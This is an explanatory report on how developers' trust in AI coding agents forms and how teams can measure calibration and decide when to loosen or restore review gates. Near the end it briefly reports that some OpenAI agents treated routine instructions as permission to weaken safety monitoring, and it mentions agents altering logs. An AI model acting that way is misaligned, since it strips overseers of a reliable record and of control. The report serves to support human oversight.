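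People can also overreact to bad advice from an AI. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that when people followed AI advice that turned out worse than their own judgement, they trusted the AI less on the next task and did worse on it. An AI that is worse than a person in a particular case can still be better on average.

After a failure, trust usually falls quickly and returns slowly. In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021), people rated their trust in automation at successive road intersections. Their ratings fell sharply when the automation performed unreliably, then rose gradually if there were no further failures. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a study of people working with robots, found that a severe failure reduced trust more when it followed a mild one. Participants' ratings of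 the robot's intelligence showed little of this effect and seemed to depend only on its latest performance.

An explanation can speed up the recovery of trust. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), 38 people played a game with a robot that did something to break their trust. By the end, average trust was 7.89, nearly its earlier level, among those who received an explanation and 6.21 among the others. But an agent can give a fluent explanation for deleting a table without becoming any less likely to delete another, and the developer's trust would then recover without good reason.

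Trust may also change in jumps. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used AI help with grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 trials, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of trials, they gave the same estimate as before. They were more likely to change it when the result was further from what they had expected.

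On average, people moved their estimates about half the distance set by a statistical benchmark, but when they did move them, they went almost the full distance. Biswas and colleagues caution that an unchanged answer doesn't prove that a belief stayed the same, because people round their answers and may not bother to report small changes. Even so, a developer may approve 20 sound changes without revising their opinion of the agent, then revise it sharply after one surprise.

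Research on programmers is scarcer. For *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), Shah, Porter and colleagues surveyed 71 computer science students. About half had never used GitHub Copilot. Average trust in Copilot rose after a class with demonstrations and a short exercise, and was higher still after a ten-day project on a large existing program. Students said they trusted Copilot more after seeing it produce correct code and learning how it used the rest of the program. Incorrect suggestions were a main reason for trusting it less.

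After the project, many students also stressed that Copilot needs a competent programmer to check or correct its work. They had become more confident in the tool and clearer about its limits. This is consistent with good calibration, but higher ratings alone can't show that they trusted it the right amount.

People also use tools they don't trust much. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice over six months. One said they might ask an AI a question but didn't trust the answer enough to "hang my reputation on it", and would always look for confirmation elsewhere. A count of that developer's questions would not show this checking.

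### What experienced users of Claude Code do differently

Usage records cover far more people than experiments do, but they show only behaviour. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic interpreted the gradual rise as a sign of steadily growing trust.

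The share of turns that users interrupted also rose with experience, from about 5% to about 9%. A turn is a stretch of work that the agent does before handing control back to the user. Anthropic interprets the increase as people moving from approving each step to supervising the agent's work and stepping in when something needs correcting.

Anthropic reports that the longest agent turns nearly doubled in length between late September 2025 and early January 2026, with the cutoff for the longest 0.1% rising from about 25 minutes to over 45. This growth was smooth, without a jump at each new model release, which Anthropic took as a sign that existing models could already handle more autonomy than people were giving them. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic*, a set of notes on the study.

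Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This drop does not necessarily conflict with the rise in interruptions, which comes from comparing users with more and less experience and is counted per turn. The staff figures compare earlier and later periods, during which the agent improved.

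### Other explanations for the same numbers

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of closer supervision than it seems. Users who approve each action can stop a mistake by refusing the action, but after turning approvals off they have to interrupt the agent. For example, a developer who approves by hand might interrupt 5 turns in 100 and refuse an action in another 6, then interrupt 9 in 100 after turning approvals off. Interruptions would nearly double, but the developer would correct the agent in 9 turns per 100 instead of 11.

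More automatic approval could also have causes other than growing trust:

- **Familiarity with the settings.** Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, and a new user may not have known how to change that. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the increase may come from users adjusting the product to preferences they already had. If people discover the setting at different times, the average will rise smoothly even if nobody's trust changes.
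- **Easier tasks.** Users may learn which jobs the agent does well and give it more of them. This would make automatic approval safer without making anyone more trusting of the agent in general. It doesn't readily explain the rise in interruptions, and it fits poorly with the staff figures, since success on the hardest tasks improved too.
- **Better models.** People reached their later sessions at later dates, often with newer models. The smooth growth in turn length suggests that new releases weren't the only cause, but people may take weeks to notice that a model has improved and change their habits.
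- **Fatigue.** Someone who is tired of prompts may turn them off without thinking any better of the agent, just as repeated approvals may reflect fatigue.
- **Careful users leaving.** The average can rise even if no individual changes. Suppose 20 of 100 new users approve everything automatically and 80 don't. If 50 of those 80 stop before reaching 750 sessions, the remaining group has 20 automatic approvers out of 50, or 40%.

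The possibility that careful users left is especially important because the automatic approval figures cover users who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study appeared in February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day or more, including weekends. Such heavy users may have differed from most new users from the start.

Following the same people over time would rule out this last explanation. A later Anthropic report covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, but an average of fewer than two sessions per person is too few to show how anyone's habits changed. Newer figures are also harder to interpret because Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users in August 2026, so a session without manual approval no longer means that the user chose to skip it.

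The usage data show that experienced users let the agent do more without asking for approval. Anthropic's interpretation is plausible, and the staff figures fit it best, because staff intervened less as the agent succeeded more. But those figures would look much the same if busy staff had watched less closely while the agent happened to improve.

### The same agent, but different amounts of freedom

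Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and found little agreement on which activities need closer supervision, which suggests that the developers didn't base an agent's freedom mainly on the risk of the work. Respondents rated how independently their agents worked in each of 11 activities, from 1 for close supervision to 5 for independent work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between activities explained 2.1%.

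53% of respondents gave agents a 4 or 5 for testing, compared with 39% for security and compliance. An agent's freedom would be much easier to predict from who was using it than from what it was doing. If two developers at the same shop use the same agent for similar migrations and only one reads the results, at least one of them is probably relying on it too much or too little.

The remaining 70.3% of the variation includes measurement error and differences in how each individual supervises different activities. One developer may supervise security work closely and leave documentation to the agent, while another does the reverse. Both would be considering the activity, but their choices would cancel out in the averages, so the 2.1% doesn't show that developers ignore risk.

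Care in reviewing the agent's code also didn't carry over to approving its actions. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance. The most common type was using the internet or other connected services, which 36% often approved this way. The least common was reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21%.

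Developers who inspected diffs were an exception. They less often approved four types of risky action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings, without looking closely. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Alternatively, people who read diffs may be careful in general.

Among developers aware of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier users could both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. Incidents that happen to other people may have little effect on a developer's trust in an agent that has worked well for them. Wu and colleagues didn't ask developers to rate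 their trust, so the survey can't test this.

Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who give an agent more freedom also add protections, such as a sandbox or narrower access. They compared freedom in each activity with the use of each safeguard, and none of the 110 comparisons showed a reliable link. However, greater freedom was linked to approving more actions without close review in 48 of 77 comparisons.

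Half of the respondents admitted they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. They relied on the code without trusting it much. 46% of respondents worried about being held responsible for code they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs.

All these results depend on what people remembered and chose to report about a typical month. Approving an action without close review can be sensible if the command is familiar and harmless. The survey also didn't ask which actions people had approved in advance through standing rules. If people tended to choose high ratings for everything, unrelated habits could appear connected, although some patterns in the answers make this less likely.

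Wu and colleagues recruited respondents through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and the paid survey platform Prolific. All respondents were using agents at the time, so the survey missed developers who had given up on them. About 64% lived in the United States. The researchers discarded most of the 583 submissions, including 251 that were completed too quickly. This filtering may have removed some honest answers and kept some false ones. The main results were in the same direction in both recruitment groups. Because respondents were surveyed only once, the researchers can't tell whether trust, workload or habit came first.

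### How to tell trust from reliance

The students' rising ratings and the scores in the laboratory experiments are direct evidence about trust, because people reported their expectations. Automatic approval, longer turns, fewer interventions and approving actions unread are evidence of reliance. More interruptions show only that people corrected the agent this way more often. Trust may have contributed to any of these changes in behaviour, but so may a default setting or a busy week. For the same reason, Shah and colleagues chose not to measure trust by the share of Copilot's suggestions that programmers accept.

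To tell trust from reliance, the shop has to record both:

1. **Expectations.** The team asks each developer, "Of this agent's next 20 migrations, how many do you expect to have no serious fault?" It asks separately about other kinds of work, such as page edits, and before the developer sees the results.
2. **Checking.** The tools log how long each diff was open, which tests the developer ran, and every refusal, interruption and request for changes. The log also includes the prompts that appeared, because a developer can't refuse an action that never triggered one.
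3. **Changes to settings.** When someone widens a standing rule or turns off approvals, the tool records whether this was a new default, a team policy or the developer's own choice, and asks for a one-line reason.
4. **Circumstances.** Each record includes the model version, the type of task, the number of changes waiting for review and how many prompts the developer has already answered that day.

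The team doesn't need to ask developers about their expectations after every task. When Guo and Yang's model received a new trust rating every ten trials instead of every two, its typical error rose only from about 6 percentage points to about 7. Asking less often would also give developers fewer prompts to click through.

Suppose that in March the shop's developer expected 15 of the next 20 migrations to be sound, and in June they expect 19. If they now spend two minutes on each diff instead of ten, growing trust is a likely reason. If they still expect 15 but spend less time reading, the team should look at the developer's workload, the length of the review queue and recent changes to the settings. If they expect 19 but still spend ten minutes on each diff, trust has grown without an increase in reliance, perhaps because company policy requires a full reading.

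The team also has to record who else will check the work. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same code change requires different evidence depending on whether a developer reads it before accepting it. If nobody does, a subtle fault may go unnoticed until the live system fails. A developer who spends two minutes on a migration because a colleague will read it carefully is relying on the colleague as well as the agent.

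## Measuring whether confidence matches quality

A team that has recorded what its developers expect of an agent can compare those expectations with how the work turned out. It should check whether confidence is too high or too low on average, and whether developers are more confident in good changes than in bad ones.

### Two tests that can disagree

Suppose three teams each review 100 changes, of which 80 are sound and 20 have a serious fault. Before anyone knows which changes are faulty, the reviewers state the chance that each one is sound.

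| | Average confidence in the 80 sound changes | Average confidence in the 20 faulty ones | Average for all 100 | Right on average? | Higher for good work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 80% | 80% | 80% | Yes | No |
| Team B | 95% | 75% | 91% | No, 11 points too high | Yes |
| Team C | 90% | 40% | 80% | Yes | Yes |

Team A knows how good the agent is overall but can't tell which changes are faulty. If it has time to reread 20 of them, its ratings won't help it choose, so it will find about four faults, the same as if it picked at random. Team B is overconfident, but it tends to be less sure of the faulty changes, so rereading the ones it is least sure of would find more. Its overconfidence is also easier to correct, because it can subtract about 11 points from its estimates.

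In Lee and See's terms, Team A has good calibration but poor resolution. If a study reports only average confidence, readers can't tell Team A from Team C.

### Beliefs about speed

The best-known mismatch between confidence in AI coding tools and their results concerns speed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and a random draw then decided whether they could use AI for that task.

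The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

Their forecasts for individual tasks were much better. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They could predict which tasks would take longer, but they misjudged how AI affected the time. One likely reason is that nobody did the same task both ways, so a developer who finished a task in two hours with AI didn't see that it would have taken less time without it.

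The trial measured time reported by the developers and didn't score their code. It therefore shows that people can use a tool for many hours and still misjudge its effect, which is a different mistake from accepting faulty code.

The slowdown result is also out of date. METR (2026) reported on a second trial, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no change, so either result could be due to chance.

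METR considers these figures weak evidence because some developers and tasks were missing from the data. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The missing tasks were probably ones where AI helps most, so the true gain may be larger. METR thinks developers probably were faster with AI by early 2026.

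People who now believe that AI speeds them up may therefore be right, but their estimates of how much are still doubtful. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI increased their speed and the value of their work. The median estimate for speed was three times, while the median estimates for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 result. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

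Confidence can also be too low. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which developers using GitHub Copilot finished a small, self-contained task 56% faster but estimated a gain of about 35%. The 95% confidence interval for the measured gain was 21% to 89%, which includes their estimate, so they may have been right.

### Beliefs about security

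*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava et al., 2022) compared participants' confidence with the quality of their code. The 47 participants, mostly students, worked on short programs in which security mistakes are easy to make. Thirty-three had an assistant based on an early OpenAI coding model, and 14 had none.

The group with the assistant wrote less secure answers on four of the five tasks analysed. On a database task, 36% of them wrote code that would let an attacker run commands on the database, compared with 7% of the other group. Yet on every task, the group with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the other group rated theirs. After Perry and colleagues adjusted for people's backgrounds, the difference in actual security across all five tasks narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

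Their data also bear on the second test. Among people with the assistant, those who wrote insecure answers trusted it more than those who wrote secure ones. On a task about restricting a program to one folder, average trust was 4.0 for those with insecure answers and 1.5 for those with secure ones. But only about four people with the assistant solved that task securely, and a similar gap on another task depends on a single person, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

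A newer experiment didn't find that AI made code less secure. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) asked 159 developers to build a small website with user accounts, using no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini, or the paid version. Among the 138 whose programs worked, the average security scores were 1.8, 2.1 and 2.3 out of 5, and the differences could have been due to chance.

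Developers with more programming experience scored better, but those who thought they were good at secure programming scored no better than those who didn't. The questionnaire covered their skills in general, so it can't show whether they would have recognised the weaknesses in the program they had just written.

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional engineers and observed them working with a coding agent. The engineers trusted security-critical code about as much as routine template code. None of those who did the coding tasks mentioned security in their first instruction to the agent, even if they had just described the relevant danger in the interview. Like Team A, the engineers placed similar trust in work with very different risks. The study is too small to show how common this is.

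### Choosing an agent and judging one's own checks

Developers also have opinions about which agent is best, which *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) tested with 16 users of coding agents. Each supplied a recording of a real session, and software replayed part of it with three different agents while a simulated user gave the instructions. The participants predicted how they would rank the agents, then ranked the replays without knowing which agent had produced each one.

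Fourteen of the 16 participants ranked the agents differently than they had predicted, and ten changed their first choice. Three agents can be ranked in six ways, so random guesses would have got about 13 of the 16 rankings and 11 of the first choices wrong. The predictions were no better than that. However, the blind rankings were also opinions, and they covered only a few turns of one session. Twelve participants learned that a smaller, cheaper model would have been good enough for their session.

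Even a developer's confidence in their own checking may have little to do with the checks they do. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyses 527 accounts by scientists who write code, each describing one use of AI and how the writer judged the result. Just over half of the accounts mentioned running the code, but only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person.

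The scientists' confidence in their evaluation wasn't reliably linked to the checks they described. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in themselves. When the shop's developer says they are sure about a migration, the team should ask what the developer checked. O'Brien and colleagues didn't test the code, so the confident scientists may have been right about it.

In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), users found a coding agent more helpful than a chatbot and preferred it, even though they recognised that it left them with a weaker understanding of the code. A team could ask reviewers to rate their understanding of a change separately from its quality, since a reviewer may rate code highly while admitting they don't understand it.

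### Rules of thumb for trusting an agent

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced users of agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, in July and August 2025 and published the results in June 2026. The developers used several shortcuts when reviewing finished work, which helps explain where their confidence comes from. A shortcut can indicate quality only if a faulty change would look different from a sound one to the developer using it.

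Some developers read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. Reviewers can often spot a bad approach by reading the plan, but they can't tell from the plan alone whether the agent departed from it. In Felder and colleagues' test, agents left out several things that people had added to ordinary plans.

Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One said that if people could guarantee the tests, they could treat the code as "a complete black box". Test results track quality for whatever the tests cover, but few teams can guarantee their tests.

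Skimming was common too. One developer looked over the name and inputs of each new function and asked the agent whether the doubtful ones were needed. This can reveal a missing file or a pointless function, but it is unlikely to reveal that the shop's account page never checks whose phone number it is showing. The same developer compared the agent's changes with its explanation of them, but that doesn't catch a wrong idea if the agent carried it out as explained.

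Deferring to the agent in unfamiliar areas is the least reliable shortcut. One participant usually trusted the model on details of software libraries they had never used. Another released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Faulty code also looks legitimate to someone who can't tell good Go from bad, so their confidence can't match the code's quality.

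Relying on the agent may still be sensible if it writes better Go than the developer does. But the developer should then report low confidence, so the team can see that it needs a reviewer who knows Go.

One participant gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident when their reports matched. Agreement is weaker evidence when the agents tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the shop asks two agents whether any other program still reads an old database column, and each answers such questions correctly 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time (64/68). If they tend to overlook the same program and are both wrong 15% of the time, both are right 75% of the time. When they agree, they are then right 83% of the time (75/90), hardly better than the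 80% from one agent.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) gives a reason to expect agents to share mistakes. Agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex examined finished code for 100 programming tasks and estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but only 35% of the attempts had succeeded. In one example, four agents all confidently predicted success for a failed attempt. The same model had written the code, so agents from different companies may agree on fewer errors. Telling agents to find bugs rather than verify that the code was correct reduced their overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. The shop could ask its second agent to find a program that reads the column and show the line that does this.

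The interviews can't show how often these shortcuts led to mistakes. The participants were heavy users at well-resourced companies, and they mostly gave agents small tasks, for which a quick look may often be enough. One participant read and approved every line.

### Where more delegation goes with more success

Some evidence suggests that people delegate more when delegation is likely to go well. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model used each transcript to rate the user's expertise at the task. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if they knew exactly which accounting rules a program should follow.

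The agent took about five actions per instruction from a novice and about 12 per instruction from an expert. Expert sessions also succeeded more often. On the strictest measure, which Anthropic calls verified success, the rate was 15% for novices and 28–33% for users rated intermediate or above. When a session ran into trouble, experts reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices.

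The difference in success remained when Anthropic compared sessions that matched on kind of work, estimated value, subject, month and the user's broad occupational group. If giving the agent longer runs of work is a sign of confidence, confidence and success rose together. But people who know what they want write clearer instructions, which could lengthen the agent's runs and improve its results without anyone trusting it more.

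The measure of success is a bigger problem because it partly depends on the user's confidence. A model judged from the transcript whether the user had achieved their goal. To count as a verified success, a session also needed at least one firm sign, such as passing tests, committed code, or the user saying that it worked. If an overconfident developer commits a faulty migration and thanks the agent, the session can count as a verified success.

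Both ratings came from the same transcripts, so they could also influence each other. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected the agent more than the agent corrected the user. A session that went smoothly for other reasons might make its user look more expert.

The study is good evidence that knowing the subject helps people direct an agent. But Anthropic couldn't see what happened after the sessions ended, including whether people used the code or threw it away. Someone would have to check the code later to find out whether people were right to be confident in it.

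### Asking reviewers for a forecast

A team can run that check itself with very little extra work for its reviewers. When the shop's reviewer approves a change, they also record their estimate of the chance that it will go 30 days without needing a repair, and they can't revise it later. After 30 days, someone who hasn't seen the estimate looks up whether the change needed a repair.

Suppose reviewers gave 200 changes a 90% chance, and 160 of them survived. The survival rate is 80%, so the reviewers were overconfident by 10 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much the survival rate would typically vary by chance, is:

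√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 2.8 percentage points

The gap is more than three times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. At 95% confidence, the true gap is between about 4 and 16 points.

This covers only the first test, because all 200 changes had the same rating. For the second, the shop needs changes about which its reviewers were less sure. Suppose they gave another 100 changes a 60% chance:

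- **If 50 of the 100 survive,** the reviewers are 10 points too confident in both groups, but they can tell safer changes from riskier ones.
- **If 80 of the 100 survive,** the two groups did equally well and the ratings contain no useful information. The average forecast for all 300 changes is 80%, and so is the survival rate, so the team passes the first test perfectly and fails the second.

The team also has to decide in advance what counts as a repair. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, studied how such decisions affect research on agents' code. They ran 88 different analyses of how long 854,139 lines of code lasted after being added to 215 open-source projects.

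For Devin, an agent that works largely on its own, the result depended on the method of analysis. When Rahman, Begoug and Shihab treated every line of code as independent, 15 of 22 analyses found that people's code lasted longer than Devin's. Only three did when they accounted for lines in the same project tending to change together. Code from agents that developers supervise more closely, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than people's under nearly every choice of method.

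The shop's 200 changes may be linked in the same way. If ten of them use one faulty function, a single mistake could cause ten repairs, and the real margin of error would be wider than the formula gives.

The shop should count repairs rather than all later edits, because developers also edit sound code to rename things or add features. According to a summary by Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) found that developers replaced or removed agents' lines at about the same rate as human ones, but did so to correct faults about 1.5 times as often. A count of all edits would have missed that difference.

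Someone must then identify which edits are repairs. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab found that rules based on keywords in edit descriptions often disagreed with human judges, while language models agreed with the judges about as well as two people agree. They also found that the higher rate of corrections depended on how researchers identified them. The shop could have a model sort the edits and a person check the doubtful ones.

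### Why the team needs audits as well

Reverts, in which a team undoes a whole change, are easier to count than repairs. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared revert rates over 90 days and found that developers reverted code from OpenAI's Codex at half the rate of human code, and code from Devin at 1.3 times the human rate. But teams often keep a faulty change and fix it with a small new one. If the shop reverted only eight of its 40 failed changes and patched the other 32, counting only reverts would put the survival rate at 96%. The reviewers who said 90% would then appear too cautious instead of overconfident.

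Incident records miss even more faults, because a fault appears there only if it causes harm, someone notices, and someone traces the harm back to the change. A page that lets customers see each other's phone numbers by altering a web address may run for months without a complaint, and it would also pass the 30-day survival check.

A deep audit looks for faults that nobody has reported. The shop gives a random sample of surviving changes to someone who didn't review them and doesn't know the forecasts. That person reads the code, runs it and tries to break it. Suppose they audit 40 of the 160 survivors and find serious faults in four. At that rate, about 16 of the 160 would have serious faults, leaving about 144 sound changes out of 200, or 72%.

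The reviewers forecast survival, so 10 points is still the fair measure of their error. The audit shows that survival overstates quality, in this case by about 8 points. With only 40 audits, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 16 points.

Random sampling also helps with two problems in the repair records. Developers may look harder at changes that a reviewer doubted, find more faults there and so make the doubts seem justified. They may also leave a fault alone until day 31 if they know that someone is counting repairs. An auditor who gives every sampled change the same attention avoids the first problem and can catch faults that developers have put off repairing.

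The sample has to include changes that reviewers rejected, which a measure of survival alone would leave out. Without these changes, the shop could learn that its reviewers are too trusting but not that they are too suspicious. It would also lose most of the low ratings, which it needs for the second test. METR's follow-up had a similar gap, because developers held back tasks that could have changed the result.

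Reviewers should therefore record a forecast before deciding on a change. For a rejected change, the forecast is the chance that it would have survived 30 days if merged, and the auditor examines the rejected version in a test copy of the system. Suppose reviewers gave rejected changes a 30% chance on average, and an audit of 30 finds 18 (60%) sound. The standard error is about 9 points, so even this small sample suggests that reviewers rejected a lot of good work. The comparison is approximate because some sound changes would have needed repairs for other reasons, and some faults would have gone unnoticed for 30 days.

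### The missing long-term study

No published study appears to have followed the same developers over time and measured their trust in an agent, how carefully they checked its work, and the faults that later emerged in what they approved. Several cover part of this:

| Study | Same people over time? | Stated confidence? | Checking? | Later faults? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Habituation at the Gate* | Yes, over seven months | No | Yes, from review records | No |
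| *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* | Yes, twice in six months | Yes, as general perceptions | Only as reported | No |
| Rahman, Begoug and Shihab | No, it follows code | No | No | Yes, through later edits |
| Becker, Rush and colleagues | Yes, for a few months | Yes, about speed | Partly, from screen recordings | No |

*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* surveyed 95 engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. According to its review of earlier research, studies of code repositories didn't ask developers any questions, and studies that combined long activity records with a survey ran the survey only once.

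Without such a study, nobody can say whether the reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* approved more because the agents had improved or because the reviewers had stopped looking closely. If the reviewers' confidence rose, a fall in later faults would justify the extra approvals, while steady or rising faults would be a sign of overreliance. The shop could answer this for its own reviewers by asking for forecasts on every change for a year and keeping each person's forecasts, reading times and audit results together.

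## Deciding when to give an agent more freedom, and when to take it back

After a year of forecasts and audits, the shop might learn that its reviewers almost never find a fault in certain kinds of change. It could then stop requiring merge review for those changes. If the team decides this for one class of work at a time and writes down the conditions beforehand, it is less likely to drop the gate because everyone is busy, or to restore it because of one memorable mistake.

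### A procedure for removing a gate

1. **Define the class of actions.** The shop picks changes to the wording and layout of customer pages. Software should recognise the class, in this case by checking that a change touches only template files. If developers or the agent chose the label, riskier changes would soon end up in the class that skips review.
2. **Set a tolerable failure rate.** A review of a page edit takes five minutes, worth $5, and a layout fault that reaches customers costs about $500 to deal with. Below a failure rate of 1% (5/500), even a reviewer who caught every fault would save less than the reviews cost.
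3. **Collect checked cases.** The team decides in advance how many it needs and how thoroughly to check them.
4. **Loosen for that class only.** Migrations and changes to who can see what still go to a reviewer.
5. **Keep sampling.** Someone fully checks a random share of the edits that now merge unread.
6. **Name in advance what restores the gate.** The list might include a fault in a sampled edit, any exposure of customer data, a new model and a new tool.

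### How much evidence a clean record provides

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n cases in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

With 300 fully checked edits and no failures, the bound is about 1%, which just meets the shop's limit.

This bound assumes that the checks would have caught every failure. If they catch only a share c of the failures, some faulty edits look clean, and the bound rises to about 3/(c × n). Paid testers refused only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. Reviewers who caught failures at that rate would need more than seven times as many clean edits to support the same claim.

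| Share of failures the checks catch | Upper bound after 300 clean cases | Clean cases needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | about 300 |
| 89% | 1.1% | about 340 |
| 50% | 2.0% | about 600 |
| 13.6% | 7.3% | about 2,200 |
| 5% | 20% | about 6,000 |

A team that has measured its catch rate with planted tests should use the low end of the estimated range. If the estimate is 30% but the true rate could be as low as 21%, 300 clean cases support an upper bound of 4.7% on the agent's error rate, rather than 3.3%.

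Restarting the count after every failure invalidates the calculation. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 cases without a failure, but it will eventually pass if the team keeps restarting. The team should count the failure and continue. With one failure, it needs about 470 cases to reach an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate.

The record also takes effort to collect. At six page edits a day, collecting 300 takes ten weeks. If a full check takes 15 minutes instead of five, the extra work comes to 50 hours. Removing the gate saves 30 minutes a day, but sampling one edit in ten takes about nine of those minutes. The shop therefore needs about 143 working days to recover the 50 hours, not counting any faults that get through. With 30 edits a day, it would need only about 29. Common actions are therefore the best candidates for this procedure.

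### Updating the estimate case by case

The team can also keep a running estimate of the agent's failure rate with a Beta-Bernoulli update. A Bernoulli trial is an event with two possible outcomes, here failure or success. The Beta distribution, which Guo and Yang used to model trust, here describes how plausible each possible failure rate is. It has two parameters, a and b, and starting both at 1 treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. Each failure adds 1 to a, each success adds 1 to b, and the estimated failure rate is a / (a + b).

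| Point in the record | a | b | Estimated failure rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 50% | 95% |
| After 300 successes | 1 | 301 | 0.33% | 1.0% |
| After one failure | 2 | 301 | 0.66% | 1.6% |

Failures and successes count equally here, unlike in the trust model. After 300 clean edits, the distribution also gives about a 50% chance (301/601) that the next 300 will all succeed, so a failure among them should not surprise the shop.

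Simple counting no longer works when the checks miss failures, because an edit that looks clean may still be faulty. If p is the probability that an edit is faulty and c is the probability that the checks catch a faulty edit, an edit looks clean with probability 1 − c × p. Each clean-looking edit is therefore weaker evidence that p is low. With a catch rate of 13.6%, the estimate of p after 300 apparently clean cases is 2.4% instead of 0.33%.

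The starting values can also hide an assumption. A team that starts with b = 99 because the agent "seems reliable" has credited it with 98 successes that nobody checked.

### Why rare disasters stay possible

Suppose an agent would destroy data worth $1 million in one of every 10,000 live migrations. At that risk, even an inattentive review saves more than it costs. Yet the agent would still have a 97% chance of completing 300 migrations without a disaster. If the team initially thought the agent was equally likely to have this failure rate or to be perfect, 300 clean migrations should raise the probability that it is perfect only from 50% to about 51%.

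The shop would need about 30,000 clean migrations to bound the disaster rate at one in 10,000, but it runs only a few dozen a year. It could run thousands on test copies, but those may lack the conditions that cause the disaster, such as an old customer record in an unusual format. For such actions, the shop should keep the gate and reduce the potential loss, for instance by taking a backup right before each migration.

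### Sampling after the gate has gone

Suppose the failure rate for page edits rises to 5% after the shop stops reviewing them. If someone fully checks one edit in ten, they will find the first failure after an average of about 200 edits, or nearly seven weeks. By then, about ten faulty edits will have gone out. Checking one in five would halve both the delay and the number of faulty edits.

The team also has to choose how many failures should lead it to restore the gate. It samples about 36 edits in a quarter of 60 working days. If it restores the gate after one failure, it has an 84% chance of doing so within the quarter when the failure rate is 5%, and a 17% chance when the rate is an acceptable 0.5%. If it waits for two failures, these chances fall to 54% and 1%. Restoring the gate unnecessarily costs the shop only $30 a day in reviews, so one failure is the better trigger here.

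An agent shouldn't be able to change the logs or the software that picks the sample. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. If an agent tries to do any of this, the team should restore the gate immediately, because they can no longer rely on their record of what the agent did.

### When the model, the tools or the task change

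All these calculations assume that future cases resemble past ones. A new task or tool can break that assumption. If the shop lets its agent upload product photos, even a routine page edit could overwrite stored files, which never happened in the first 300 cases.

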